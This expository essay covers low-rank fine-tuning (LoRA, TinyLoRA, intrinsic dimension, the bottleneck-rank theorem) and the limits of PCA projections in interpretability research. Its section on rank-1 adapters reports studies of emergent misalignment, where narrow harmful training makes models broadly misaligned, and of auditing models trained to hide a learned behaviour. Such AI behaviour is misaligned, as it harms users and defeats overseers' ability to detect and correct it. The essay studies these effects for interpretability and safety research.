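Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training really has to adjust. They listed a network's D weights in one long vector θ, chose a random D × d matrix P, and trained only the d numbers in a short vector z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension of the task. It differs from the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations. The simplest example has 1,000 weights, where the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten requirements leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost always intersects this set, just as a random line in three dimensions almost always crosses a given plane. In effect, the intrinsic dimension is the number of requirements that a task places on the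 weights. A network of 199,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits reached 90 per cent of its usual accuracy with about 750 trained numbers.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to models already trained on large amounts of text. RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases with 90 per cent of the accuracy it reached with full fine-tuning. A similar task with about 100 times as many examples needed 774. The 90 per cent threshold is lenient, because if full fine-tuning reaches 90 per cent accuracy, a score of 81 per cent is enough, and guessing on a yes-or-no task gets half the answers right.

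The trends are more informative than the individual counts. The number of dimensions required fell steadily during pre-training, and larger models tended to need fewer. The tasks had not changed, so the fall must reflect how well the model was prepared for them. The counts are only upper bounds, because a random subspace is rarely the best one. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) chose the subspace by observing ordinary training, which reduced the number of dimensions about tenfold.

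These counts are not ranks, because even when d is 1, the update to each weight matrix is one number multiplied by a fixed random matrix, which normally has full rank.

### Low-rank adaptation

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, took inspiration from this work but proposed a different restriction, on the rank of the change to each matrix. Low-rank adaptation freezes an m × n weight matrix W and replaces it with

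W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B is m × r, A is r × n, and the constant α controls the size of the update. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is unchanged at first. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, A and B contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

If b₁, b₂, … are the columns of B and a₁, a₂, … are the rows of A, the update adds this to the layer's output for an activation x:

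(α/r) · (b₁(a₁·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)).

Each term measures x along one direction and produces an output along another. This resembles detecting one feature and activating a second, which is why adapters look promising for interpretability.

Hu and colleagues tested several ranks of update on GPT-3, which is 12,288 dimensions wide. On one task, turning questions into database queries, they adapted two attention matrices in each layer and got 73.4 per cent accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64, compared with 73.8 per cent for full fine-tuning. These differences are within the experiment's noise. The rank applies to each matrix separately, so across GPT-3's 96 layers the rank-1 update still read from 192 directions in total.

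Hu and colleagues also compared one middle-layer update with the original matrix W, measuring size by the square root of the sum of squared entries. W had a size of 0.32 when restricted to the update's four directions, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for W's four strongest directions. The update had a size of 6.91, about 21.5 times that of W in the same directions. They suggest that fine-tuning amplifies features that the model learned in pre-training but did not emphasise. The measurement shows that the update amplifies weak directions of W, but not that those directions correspond to recognisable concepts.

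They did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task. They thought retraining every weight could certainly work better if the new task were in a language the model had not seen in pre-training.

### How much an adapter can learn

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and co-workers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested when limiting the rank matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, choosing the best learning rate for each. When trained on example answers, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, saw the same pattern, with ranks 1 and 4 starting to fall behind when the training set reached 30,000 examples.

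In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters were enough to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by counting bits. The model writes its own attempts at each problem, so the only new information about the task is the reward, which is about one bit per attempt. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. Training on example answers can supply about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer can supply about a thousand times as much information as the reward for one attempt.

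Both figures are upper limits, and the limit of one bit per attempt applies only to algorithms that learn from a single final reward. Even so, the argument suggests that a rank-1 update may succeed because the training supplied little information, even if the resulting behaviour uses thousands of features.

A poor result from LoRA is also weak evidence that a task needs a high rank. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA lagged behind full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but several factors besides rank can cause such a gap. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers alone, even with the same number of parameters. LoRA also lost more performance than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, and raising the rank did not help. Tastan and colleagues narrowed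 the gap in *LoFT* by making the optimizer's internal averages behave more as they do in full fine-tuning.

Raising the rank can even do harm. *Structure Over Scale*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that reinforcement learning failed abruptly and irreversibly once the rank passed a threshold. It argues that a high-rank adapter has more ways to earn rewards without coherent reasoning. Rank can't be the only cause, because full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit the rank, had a milder form of the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab saw almost identical progress at every rank, but it compared each rank at its best learning rate, which could hide failures at other learning rates.

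### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller than rank 1 normally allows. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and trains only a recombination of them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

U holds the two output directions, Σ holds their singular values, and V holds the two input directions. All three stay fixed. R is a 2 × 2 matrix equal to a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and many layers share the same weights for this sum. The update to each matrix has rank at most 2, and the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

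The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning. The average covers six sets of mathematics problems, including the two shown.

| Trained numbers | School word problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (MATH 500) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
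| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) produced about two-thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 per cent. Supervised training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. On the school word problems, 13 numbers gave 91 per cent accuracy with reinforcement learning and 83 per cent with supervised training. The paper gives the untrained model's score on that test as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain and the harder problems are better evidence.

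Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold instructions for solving competition problems, so almost all of the ability must already have been in the frozen weights, and the update made the model use it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may only have to change the model's style, for example by making its solutions longer. As in Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar size, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so other subjects might need larger updates.

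TinyLoRA also differs from the GPT-3 update in being confined to the strongest directions of each matrix, which the GPT-3 update mostly avoided. Both updates worked well, though on different models and tasks, so a successful update's directions may depend on the method as much as the task.

### Different updates for the same task

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found more direct evidence of this by comparing the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the strongest vectors stayed close to the original ones. With LoRA, some of the strongest were unlike any original vector, even when both methods reached the same accuracy. The paper calls these vectors intruder dimensions. Each is a mixture of many original singular vectors, with only a small component along each, so it still lies within the space they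 span.

LLaMA2-7B had intruder dimensions when fine-tuned with adapters of rank up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and its spectrum resembled that of full fine-tuning.

The strongest new direction, or intruder, in a fine-tuned matrix can be mostly a side effect of fine-tuning and contain little of what the model has just learned. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1 per cent. It also undid a third of the forgetting, the loss of performance on other text that fine-tuning had caused. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse.

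LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after one task. But after RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, LoRA had caused more forgetting, because each task added its own intruder dimensions.

An update can also have a high rank with few trained parameters. For example, multiplying a full-rank matrix by 1.1 is a full-rank update described by a single number. *HyperAdapt* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) extends this idea by training one scaling factor for each row and each column of the matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then has 8,192 trained parameters, as many as with rank-1 LoRA, but the update can have full rank. On a set of language tests with RoBERTa-Large, HyperAdapt scored 86.9 on average and rank-1 LoRA scored 85.0. LoRA with eight times as many trained parameters scored 87.8, and full fine-tuning scored 88.9. Changing LoRA's rank also changes the number of trained parameters,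 so experiments that vary only the rank can't show which of the two matters.

### The bottleneck-rank theorem

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct link between activations and updates. It starts from the premise that an update affects training only through what it does to the activations that reach the layer.

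Suppose we fine-tune one layer and freeze the rest of the model. Put every activation that enters this layer during training into the columns of a matrix H. An update T then affects the training loss only through the product TH. Let P be the projection onto the subspace that contains all these activations. Projecting them changes nothing, so PH = H, and therefore

(TP)H = T(PH) = TH.

T and TP give the same outputs on all the training data, but the rank of TP can't exceed the dimension of the subspace. If the activations occupied exactly 30 dimensions, the best rank-30 update would fit the data as well as any update could.

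Nguyen-Chi and colleagues prove a more general result. They define the bottleneck rank, d, as the number of independent quantities through which the loss depends on the update. They also assume a penalty on the sum of the update's singular values. (LoRA with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has the same effect.) At least one of the best updates then has a rank r that satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ d.

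If the loss depended on the update through only d = 55 numbers, rank 10 would be enough. For an ordinary layer, however, d is the number of outputs times the rank of H. With 4,096 outputs and activations that span 30 dimensions, the formula allows a rank of up to 495, while the projection argument gives 30.

Projections give tighter limits on the rank needed in attention layers. An attention head turns scores into weights with a softmax, and adding a constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change those weights, so some changes to the head have no effect. The rank needed for the matrix that computes a head's queries is at most the smallest of four numbers: the head's size, the rank of the activations that produce the queries, the rank of those that produce the keys, and the number of tokens available to attend to, minus one per prompt. With many prompts, the last number becomes very large,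 and the limit may be no lower than the head's size.

To test the limit, the researchers adapted the queries of a single head in layers 7 and 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three classification tasks. Adapters below the estimated rank learned more slowly and reached a higher training loss. Adapters at or above that rank had nearly identical loss curves, which approached the result of full fine-tuning. This supports the prediction, but in a much narrower setting than ordinary LoRA, which adapts many matrices at once.

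The theorem doesn't explain why rank 1 or 8 so often works. It depends on the exact rank of the activations, and real activations have small components in nearly every direction. On varied text, even the effective rank of the residual stream is often close to the full width. The theorem can be made approximate, because replacing T with TP changes the outputs by T(I − P)H, which is small if the activations lie close to the subspace. But later layers may depend on the small components that P removes.

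The theorem also shows that a low-rank solution exists, but not that training finds it. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training reaches either a low-rank global minimum or a clearly different high-rank solution.

Low-dimensional activations make a low-rank update sufficient, but a low-rank update can also be sufficient when activations fill the whole space, as in the earlier example of the cube. The success of a low-rank update therefore doesn't show that activations are low-dimensional.

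### From a low-rank update to features

A rank-r update can change its own layer's output only within an r-dimensional subspace, but the resulting changes in later layers can span more dimensions. Suppose a rank-1 update adds an amount s along one direction, and a later MLP layer computes ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 2). For inputs where s is 1, 2 and 3, the results are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1). These vectors are linearly independent, so the one-dimensional change now spans three dimensions. A real MLP layer has thousands of such units, and attention can pass the effects on to other tokens.

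A low-rank update can also activate a large capability that the model already has. For example, a bilingual model that normally answers in English might have a direction that makes it answer in French. A rank-1 update b(a·x) could add a nearly constant amount along this direction if the vector a pointed along the average activation. Almost every word of the answer would change, but the vocabulary and grammar would come from the frozen weights. The update's rank would reflect how simple it is to switch to French, not how many dimensions the model uses for French. If the model had never seen French, it would have no French capability to activate, as in Hu and colleagues' example of an unfamiliar language.

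Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) avoid changing the weights at all. Their method, representation fine-tuning, edits activations directly. Its main version replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Ch + c − Rh),

where the perpendicular, unit-length rows of R span a small subspace, and C and c are a trained matrix and vector. The edit removes the activation's coordinates in the subspace, Rh, and writes in new ones, Ch + c. This is like an interchange intervention, except that a trained function supplies the new coordinates instead of a second prompt. It shows that a few dimensions are enough to control a behaviour. But, as with other learned subspaces, the edit may work through a pathway that the unedited model doesn't use.

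### Reading rank-1 adapters as features

Rank-1 adapters are easier to interpret than larger ones for a mathematical reason. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A).

At rank 8, many different pairs of B and A therefore give the same update, and a single column of B has no fixed meaning. At rank 1, M is a number, so both directions are fixed apart from their length and sign. For each token, the adapter computes one number, a·x, which researchers can examine as they would a neuron's activity.

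In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct that recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the performance achieved by full fine-tuning for reasoning. They found the adapter's activations about as interpretable as those of MLP neurons. This is good evidence that the adapter responds to recognisable properties of the text. But many MLP neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the comparison doesn't show that each adapter represents a single feature.

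With larger adapters, researchers can use singular value decomposition to choose directions. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* examines models that learned an unusual behaviour and were then adversarially trained to hide it. Most of the update matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers suggest that the strongest component might hold the behaviour and the weaker ones its suppression, so that cutting each update to rank 1 would expose the behaviour. They call this speculative, because training need not put separate behaviours into separate singular components. The directions for two behaviours also may not be perpendicular, as singular vectors always are.

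The most detailed studies of rank-1 adapters concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that a single rank-1 adapter can cause this. Its new training sets also produced models that gave misaligned responses 40 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the most strongly affected open model in earlier work.

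Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, trained rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using examples of bad medical advice. Six of the adapters contributed to misalignment in general, and two contributed only within the medical domain. They also computed a "misalignment direction" by subtracting the model's average activation on aligned responses from its average on misaligned ones. Removing this direction reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data sets, including models with more adapters of higher rank. Different fine-tuning runs therefore seem to have arrived at a shared representation.

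*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the output direction of a single trained rank-1 adapter and the misalignment direction. Two random directions in a model 5,120 dimensions wide typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value, so the match is only slightly better than chance. The two directions should match if the adapter were simply adding this feature. The paper presents evidence that they share a small relevant component and that later layers turn them into similar effects. An adapter's direction can therefore trigger a behaviour effectively without being the direction that represents it.

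The training objective also matters. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) shows that a model can learn to limit its bad advice to the domain of its training examples when training includes a penalty based on KL divergence. Without the penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which was more stable and more efficient. The same harmful examples can therefore lead to two different linear representations.

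*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that LoRA may encourage the general solution, because a low-rank update might change a model's overall personality more easily than it teaches a specific skill. The rank limit could contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because emergent misalignment also occurs with full fine-tuning.

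## What a low-dimensional projection can miss

Researchers often inspect activations by projecting them onto a few dimensions, usually the leading principal components. This can mislead. The discarded dimensions may affect the model's output more than the ones kept. They may also hold features too rare or too weak to account for much variance. The projection may reproduce the model's behaviour on familiar text but not on new text. PCA can also produce patterns, such as waves, from data that do not oscillate.

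### Variance and effect

PCA ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, regardless of how strongly later layers respond to those variations. Suppose the activations have variance λ along a direction, and moving one unit along it changes an output by g. If the coordinate along that direction is replaced with its average, the mean squared change in the output is g²λ. This is 0.01 for a direction with λ = 100 and g = 0.01, but 1 for a direction with λ = 1 and g = 1. PCA would discard the second direction before the first, even though removing it changes the output far more.

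In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream onto its leading principal components at blocks 3 to 8 of the model's 12, then measured the damage using perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means the model predicts about as well as if it were guessing among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
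| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

With eight dimensions, the model could barely predict text at all. Even 256 dimensions, with 99.9 per cent of the variance, tripled its perplexity.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Salfati fitted the components to only 8,192 tokens and used 16 passages for most of the evaluation, all from one collection of Wikipedia articles. Errors also accumulate across six consecutive blocks. Salfati works for fraQtl, a compression company, and argues for storing every dimension at lower precision instead of discarding some. But none of this could easily explain a seventyfold increase.

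A more serious problem is that the 95 per cent of variance may come from only a few tokens. Two dimensions held 90 per cent of the variance after block 3, which is what massive activations would produce. If they are the cause, the leading components would mostly describe first tokens, and the projection would remove most of the other tokens' content.

This would also explain a puzzle in the results. Salfati added noise along each of the 768 principal components and found that the output was about equally sensitive to all of them. Salfati's formula defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, so with equal sensitivities, the directions with the most variance would be the most important, and PCA would be the right way to choose them. But if a few tokens supply most of the variance, then the variance among ordinary tokens, and with it the importance,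 may be spread over many more directions.

Wang and colleagues excluded tokens with extreme activations and still needed nearly all of the residual stream's directions to recover the model's loss. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that, in each of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the unembedding direction of the token the model was about to predict was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. That alone is weak evidence, since most directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular to any few axes. The paper's interventions are more informative because disrupting the low-variance remainder of the residual stream damaged the output, even though each direction in that remainder is only weakly aligned with the next token.

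The same interventions are also evidence that variance matters. Disrupting the directions with the most variance changed the output immediately, and often changed how the model interpreted its task. Disrupting the next group changed the output only several tokens later. High variance can therefore be a sign of a large effect, although low-variance directions don't necessarily have small effects.

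### Subspaces fitted to a purpose

Researchers can choose directions by what they predict instead of by variance, and the two approaches can give very different numbers of dimensions. Paris and Finn (2026) compared them in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* by predicting brain activity from language models' activations. They had recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of nine people listening to a podcast, similar recordings from three people watching the film *Cars 2*, and brain scans of eight people listening to stories.

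Let X hold a model's activations for each word and Y the brain responses. PCA uses only X. Reduced-rank regression uses both:

1. Fit a matrix W so that XW predicts Y as well as possible.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to the predictions XW and keep the k strongest patterns across recording sites, V_k.
3. Use the columns of WV_k as k directions in activation space.

Paris and Finn then projected the activations onto each kind of subspace, fitted a new regression and tested it on held-out brain responses. Reduced-rank regression came within 1 per cent of its best performance with tens of dimensions (an average of 20 for the podcast), while PCA generally needed hundreds. The smaller subspaces often did better than the full activations, probably because they left out dimensions that added only noise.

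The subspaces also worked for new participants. When the researchers found directions using all but one participant and fitted only the final regression to the one left out, tens of dimensions were again enough. The subspaces transferred less well to a different data set, partly because the words were different. Principal components also transferred poorly between data sets, so the directions with the most variance depend on the text used.

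These 20 dimensions are the ones that help predict a particular set of recordings, and there may be so few because the recordings are coarse. The low rank also appeared in a GPT-2 with random weights, so it need not reflect anything a model has learned. A subspace fitted to predict one thing can also pick up other things correlated with it. For example, the loudness of the speech was easier to read from the fitted subspace than from the principal components, even though the models received only a transcript.

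Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found a similar contrast when decoding a model's own activations. They trained a "lens", which turns an activation from the middle of a network into a prediction of the next token. It first replaces the activation h with

h + (α/r)BAh + b,

where B and A are thin matrices of rank r, as in LoRA, α sets the size of the correction and b is a trained vector. The model's own final layer then converts the result into probabilities. The limit on rank applies only to the correction, because the original h also passes through in full. A rank of 64 therefore doesn't mean that the lens reads only 64 dimensions.

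The researchers measured the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final predictions in GPT-2 small. At the last layer, a lens trained with a rank-64 correction had a divergence within 7 per cent of that of a lens with no limit on rank, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. They also trained a full-rank correction and then cut it to its 64 strongest directions, which kept only 59 per cent of its squared size and raised the divergence by 54 per cent. Projecting the full-rank correction onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the divergence more than tenfold.

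Truncating a finished matrix preserves as much of its size as possible, while training at rank 64 optimizes the correction for good predictions. Two corrections can be very different as matrices and still give almost the same predictions, because they only need to match on activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. The advantage was smaller at earlier layers. Averaged over all 12 layers, the rank-64 lens's divergence was 0.600, compared with 0.543 at full rank.

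Salfati made a related comparison in Mistral 7B using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each of two datasets, whose coordinates correlate most strongly. The 128 directions in a middle block's output that best predicted the last block's output overlapped by only 4 per cent with the first 128 principal components. By the usual measure, two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 3 per cent (128/4,096). The CCA directions also gave a 23 per cent higher R² than the principal components. However, Salfati used only 8,192 tokens, or two for each of the 4,096 dimensions, so some of the CCA directions may reflect noise.

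A subspace fitted to a purpose can still be the wrong one, because searching for a subspace that controls the output can also find pathways the model doesn't normally use. But the size of a subspace fitted to variance is only weak evidence of how many dimensions a task needs.

### Rare and difficult features

If a feature adds an amount a along its direction on a share p of tokens, and nothing on the rest, it contributes a variance of

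a²p(1 − p).

A feature of size 10 that is active once in 10,000 tokens contributes about 0.01 to the total variance, while an ordinary direction with a standard deviation of 1 contributes 1. To match that, the feature would have to be active about once in 100 tokens or have a size of about 100.

The same feature is easy to detect when it is active. Suppose the rest of the activation produces normally distributed readings along the feature's direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 5 would catch nearly every active case and wrongly flag only about 1 in 3.5 million inactive tokens. A feature can therefore contribute very little to the variance and still be very easy for later layers to read.

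This feature is harder to find in a small sample. A sample of 8,192 tokens, as in Salfati's experiment, would contain it 0.8 times on average. If its appearances were independent, the sample would have a 44 per cent chance of not containing it.

Choosing a subspace by its effect on average loss avoids discarding features just because they have low variance, but it can still discard rare ones. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and deleting it raises the loss on each of those tokens by 5, a very large increase. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005. A projection could therefore recover more than 99.9 per cent of the loss and still remove what the model needs for a rare language or an unusual kind of request.

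Common features can also have little variance if they are hard to compute. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute several features of an input and give each its own output, which made the features equally important to the task. In the simplest experiment, the input was 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

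The network's last hidden layer nevertheless varied far more with the easy feature than with the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that corresponded exactly to the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard feature took at least four components. Removing the leading components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature.

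Someone who saw only the plot would reasonably conclude that the network computed a single simple feature. Adding more easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components. t-SNE, a non-linear method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, worked better when there were few easy features but also failed once there were enough of them.

Lampinen and colleagues checked that the hard feature, though weakly represented, controlled the output. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with it present and absent, then added this difference to the activations or subtracted it. This could reverse every report of one feature without affecting reports of the other, unless the amount added or subtracted was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller amount, as expected from its lower variance.

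The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two but didn't close it. The imbalance also arises partly because a network can build a complicated feature in several ways. When the measurement included the variance due to every pattern of the relevant inputs, and not just the final answer, training on the hard feature first did close the gap.

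Features present in 10 per cent of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent. This follows partly from the formula above, since p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rarer features and 0.25 for the more common ones.

Transformers showed related biases. In the layer before the output, simpler features usually explained more variance, as did features that came earlier in the model's answer. In a task with English sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. The researchers suggest this is because there are many possible nouns but only two options for number.

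The bias toward easy features has exceptions. In one task, image networks called ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks also slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. These exceptions make variance even less useful as a guide, because researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that weakly represented features are the hard ones.

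Sparse autoencoders still have this problem to some extent. Lampinen and colleagues point out that they are trained to minimise squared error, so reconstructing high-variance features reduces their loss more than reconstructing low-variance ones.

### Projections that fail on new data

A projection can match a model almost perfectly on one set of inputs and fail on another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small transformers trained on Dyck languages, in which every sentence is a string of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]){}. There were 20 types of bracket, and up to 10 could be open at once. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The researchers scored predictions only for closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

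They trained the models on 200,000 sentences and tested them on three kinds of new sentence. The first kind repeated a pattern of opening and closing brackets from the training set but used different types of bracket. The second kind had new patterns, and the third had deeper nesting than any training sentence. The models' accuracy was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75 per cent on deeper nesting.

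Each model had two layers, with one attention head per layer. The first layer appeared to calculate each bracket's nesting depth. The head in the second layer then attended to the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth. It did this by comparing a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each earlier token.

In these models, keys and queries had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and found their strongest singular directions, then projected all keys and queries onto the first few directions and ran the rest of the model. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 per cent of familiar patterns. On new patterns, the two models' predictions differed considerably, although the original was still almost always right. Replacing each key and query with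 the centre of the nearest cluster caused the same kind of failure.

The errors suggest that the projection removed weaker directions that made finer distinctions between depths. On short sentences with new patterns, the simplified model usually attended to a bracket an even number of positions too early. One of the leading singular directions separated odd depths from even ones. That can be enough when a sentence offers few alternatives, but it cannot distinguish a depth of 4 from a depth of 6.

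On deeper nesting, a simplified version of the model with eight dimensions made many of the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, such as attending to a bracket two levels away from the right one. But it did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so a researcher relying on it would have underestimated how well the original could generalise.

A different simplification had the opposite effect. It left the keys and queries unchanged but gave all of the head's attention to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Simplifying a model can therefore also make the original appear more capable than it is.

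The familiar patterns all had at most 30 tokens, because long patterns are unlikely to occur twice. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short and long sentences with new patterns separately. They also drew fresh sentences in the same way as the training set. Almost all of these had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with new patterns. So the projection failed on ordinary sentences like those used to find its directions, as well as on unusual ones, but the test on familiar patterns was too easy to reveal this.

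The projection may miss directions the model uses for deeper nesting because they hardly appear in the training data, so fitting it to a wider range of sentences might help. For new sentences like those in training, the directions it misses were already in the data but were too weak to rank among the first four.

Friedman and colleagues then tried a more practical task, predicting the next character of computer code. They trained models with four layers of four 64-dimensional heads each on about 200,000 Java functions with at most three levels of nested brackets. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same when the original prediction was correct.

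Agreement was consistently higher for new Java functions than for functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go, and it did not visibly drop for Java functions with deeper nesting. In human-written code, a bracket's type is related to the text around it, so a model may be able to predict the type without relying on one attention head.

With 16 of a head's 64 dimensions, the drop between languages was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function than for spaces and Java's reserved words, which the model can often predict from the last few characters. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in another language. This head seemed to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. A projection is more likely to harm a precise operation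 like this than a prediction supported by several sources.

All these models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified only one part of a model at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors. The losses may be different in a large language model, but the experiments show that high agreement on one test set is not enough to establish that a simplified model behaves like the original.

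### Patterns that PCA can create

When data have an order, such as time, their projections onto principal components often form smooth waves, which can appear even when nothing in the data oscillates. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) demonstrates this with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The walk's projection onto each principal component closely follows a cosine.

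The reason is that positions share their earlier steps. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so if each has length one, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is about min(s, t), the number of steps they have in common. PCA looks for patterns v over the n steps that satisfy

Σ_s min(s, t) v(s) = λv(t) + c,

where the constant c comes from subtracting the average. Now take the second difference of both sides, which is the next value minus twice the current value plus the previous one. For min(s, t), this is −1 when t equals s and zero otherwise. The constant disappears, leaving

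v(t + 1) − 2v(t) + v(t − 1) = −v(t)/λ.

A random walk's projection onto its principal component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number and n is the total number of steps. This wave completes k half-cycles over the walk, and its variance is roughly proportional to 1/k². The first component therefore holds about 61 per cent of the variance and the second about 15 per cent, so a random walk can look low-dimensional even though each step goes in a new direction.

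Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The parabola's turning point makes the walk appear to change course halfway, though it did not. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which uses PCA to follow transformers during training, warns against reading such turning points as stages of learning. It treats the trend in its own plots as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar data showed the same trend.

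Small shifts can also create waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn on these "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience. Suppose every recording contains one identical bump, f(t), that arrives slightly early or late. For a small delay δ,

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δf′(t) + ½δ²f″(t).

The recordings therefore differ mainly by multiples of f′, which rises and then falls below zero, and of f″, which changes direction one more time than f′ does. PCA returns f′ and f″ as separate oscillating components, although each recording contains a single bump.

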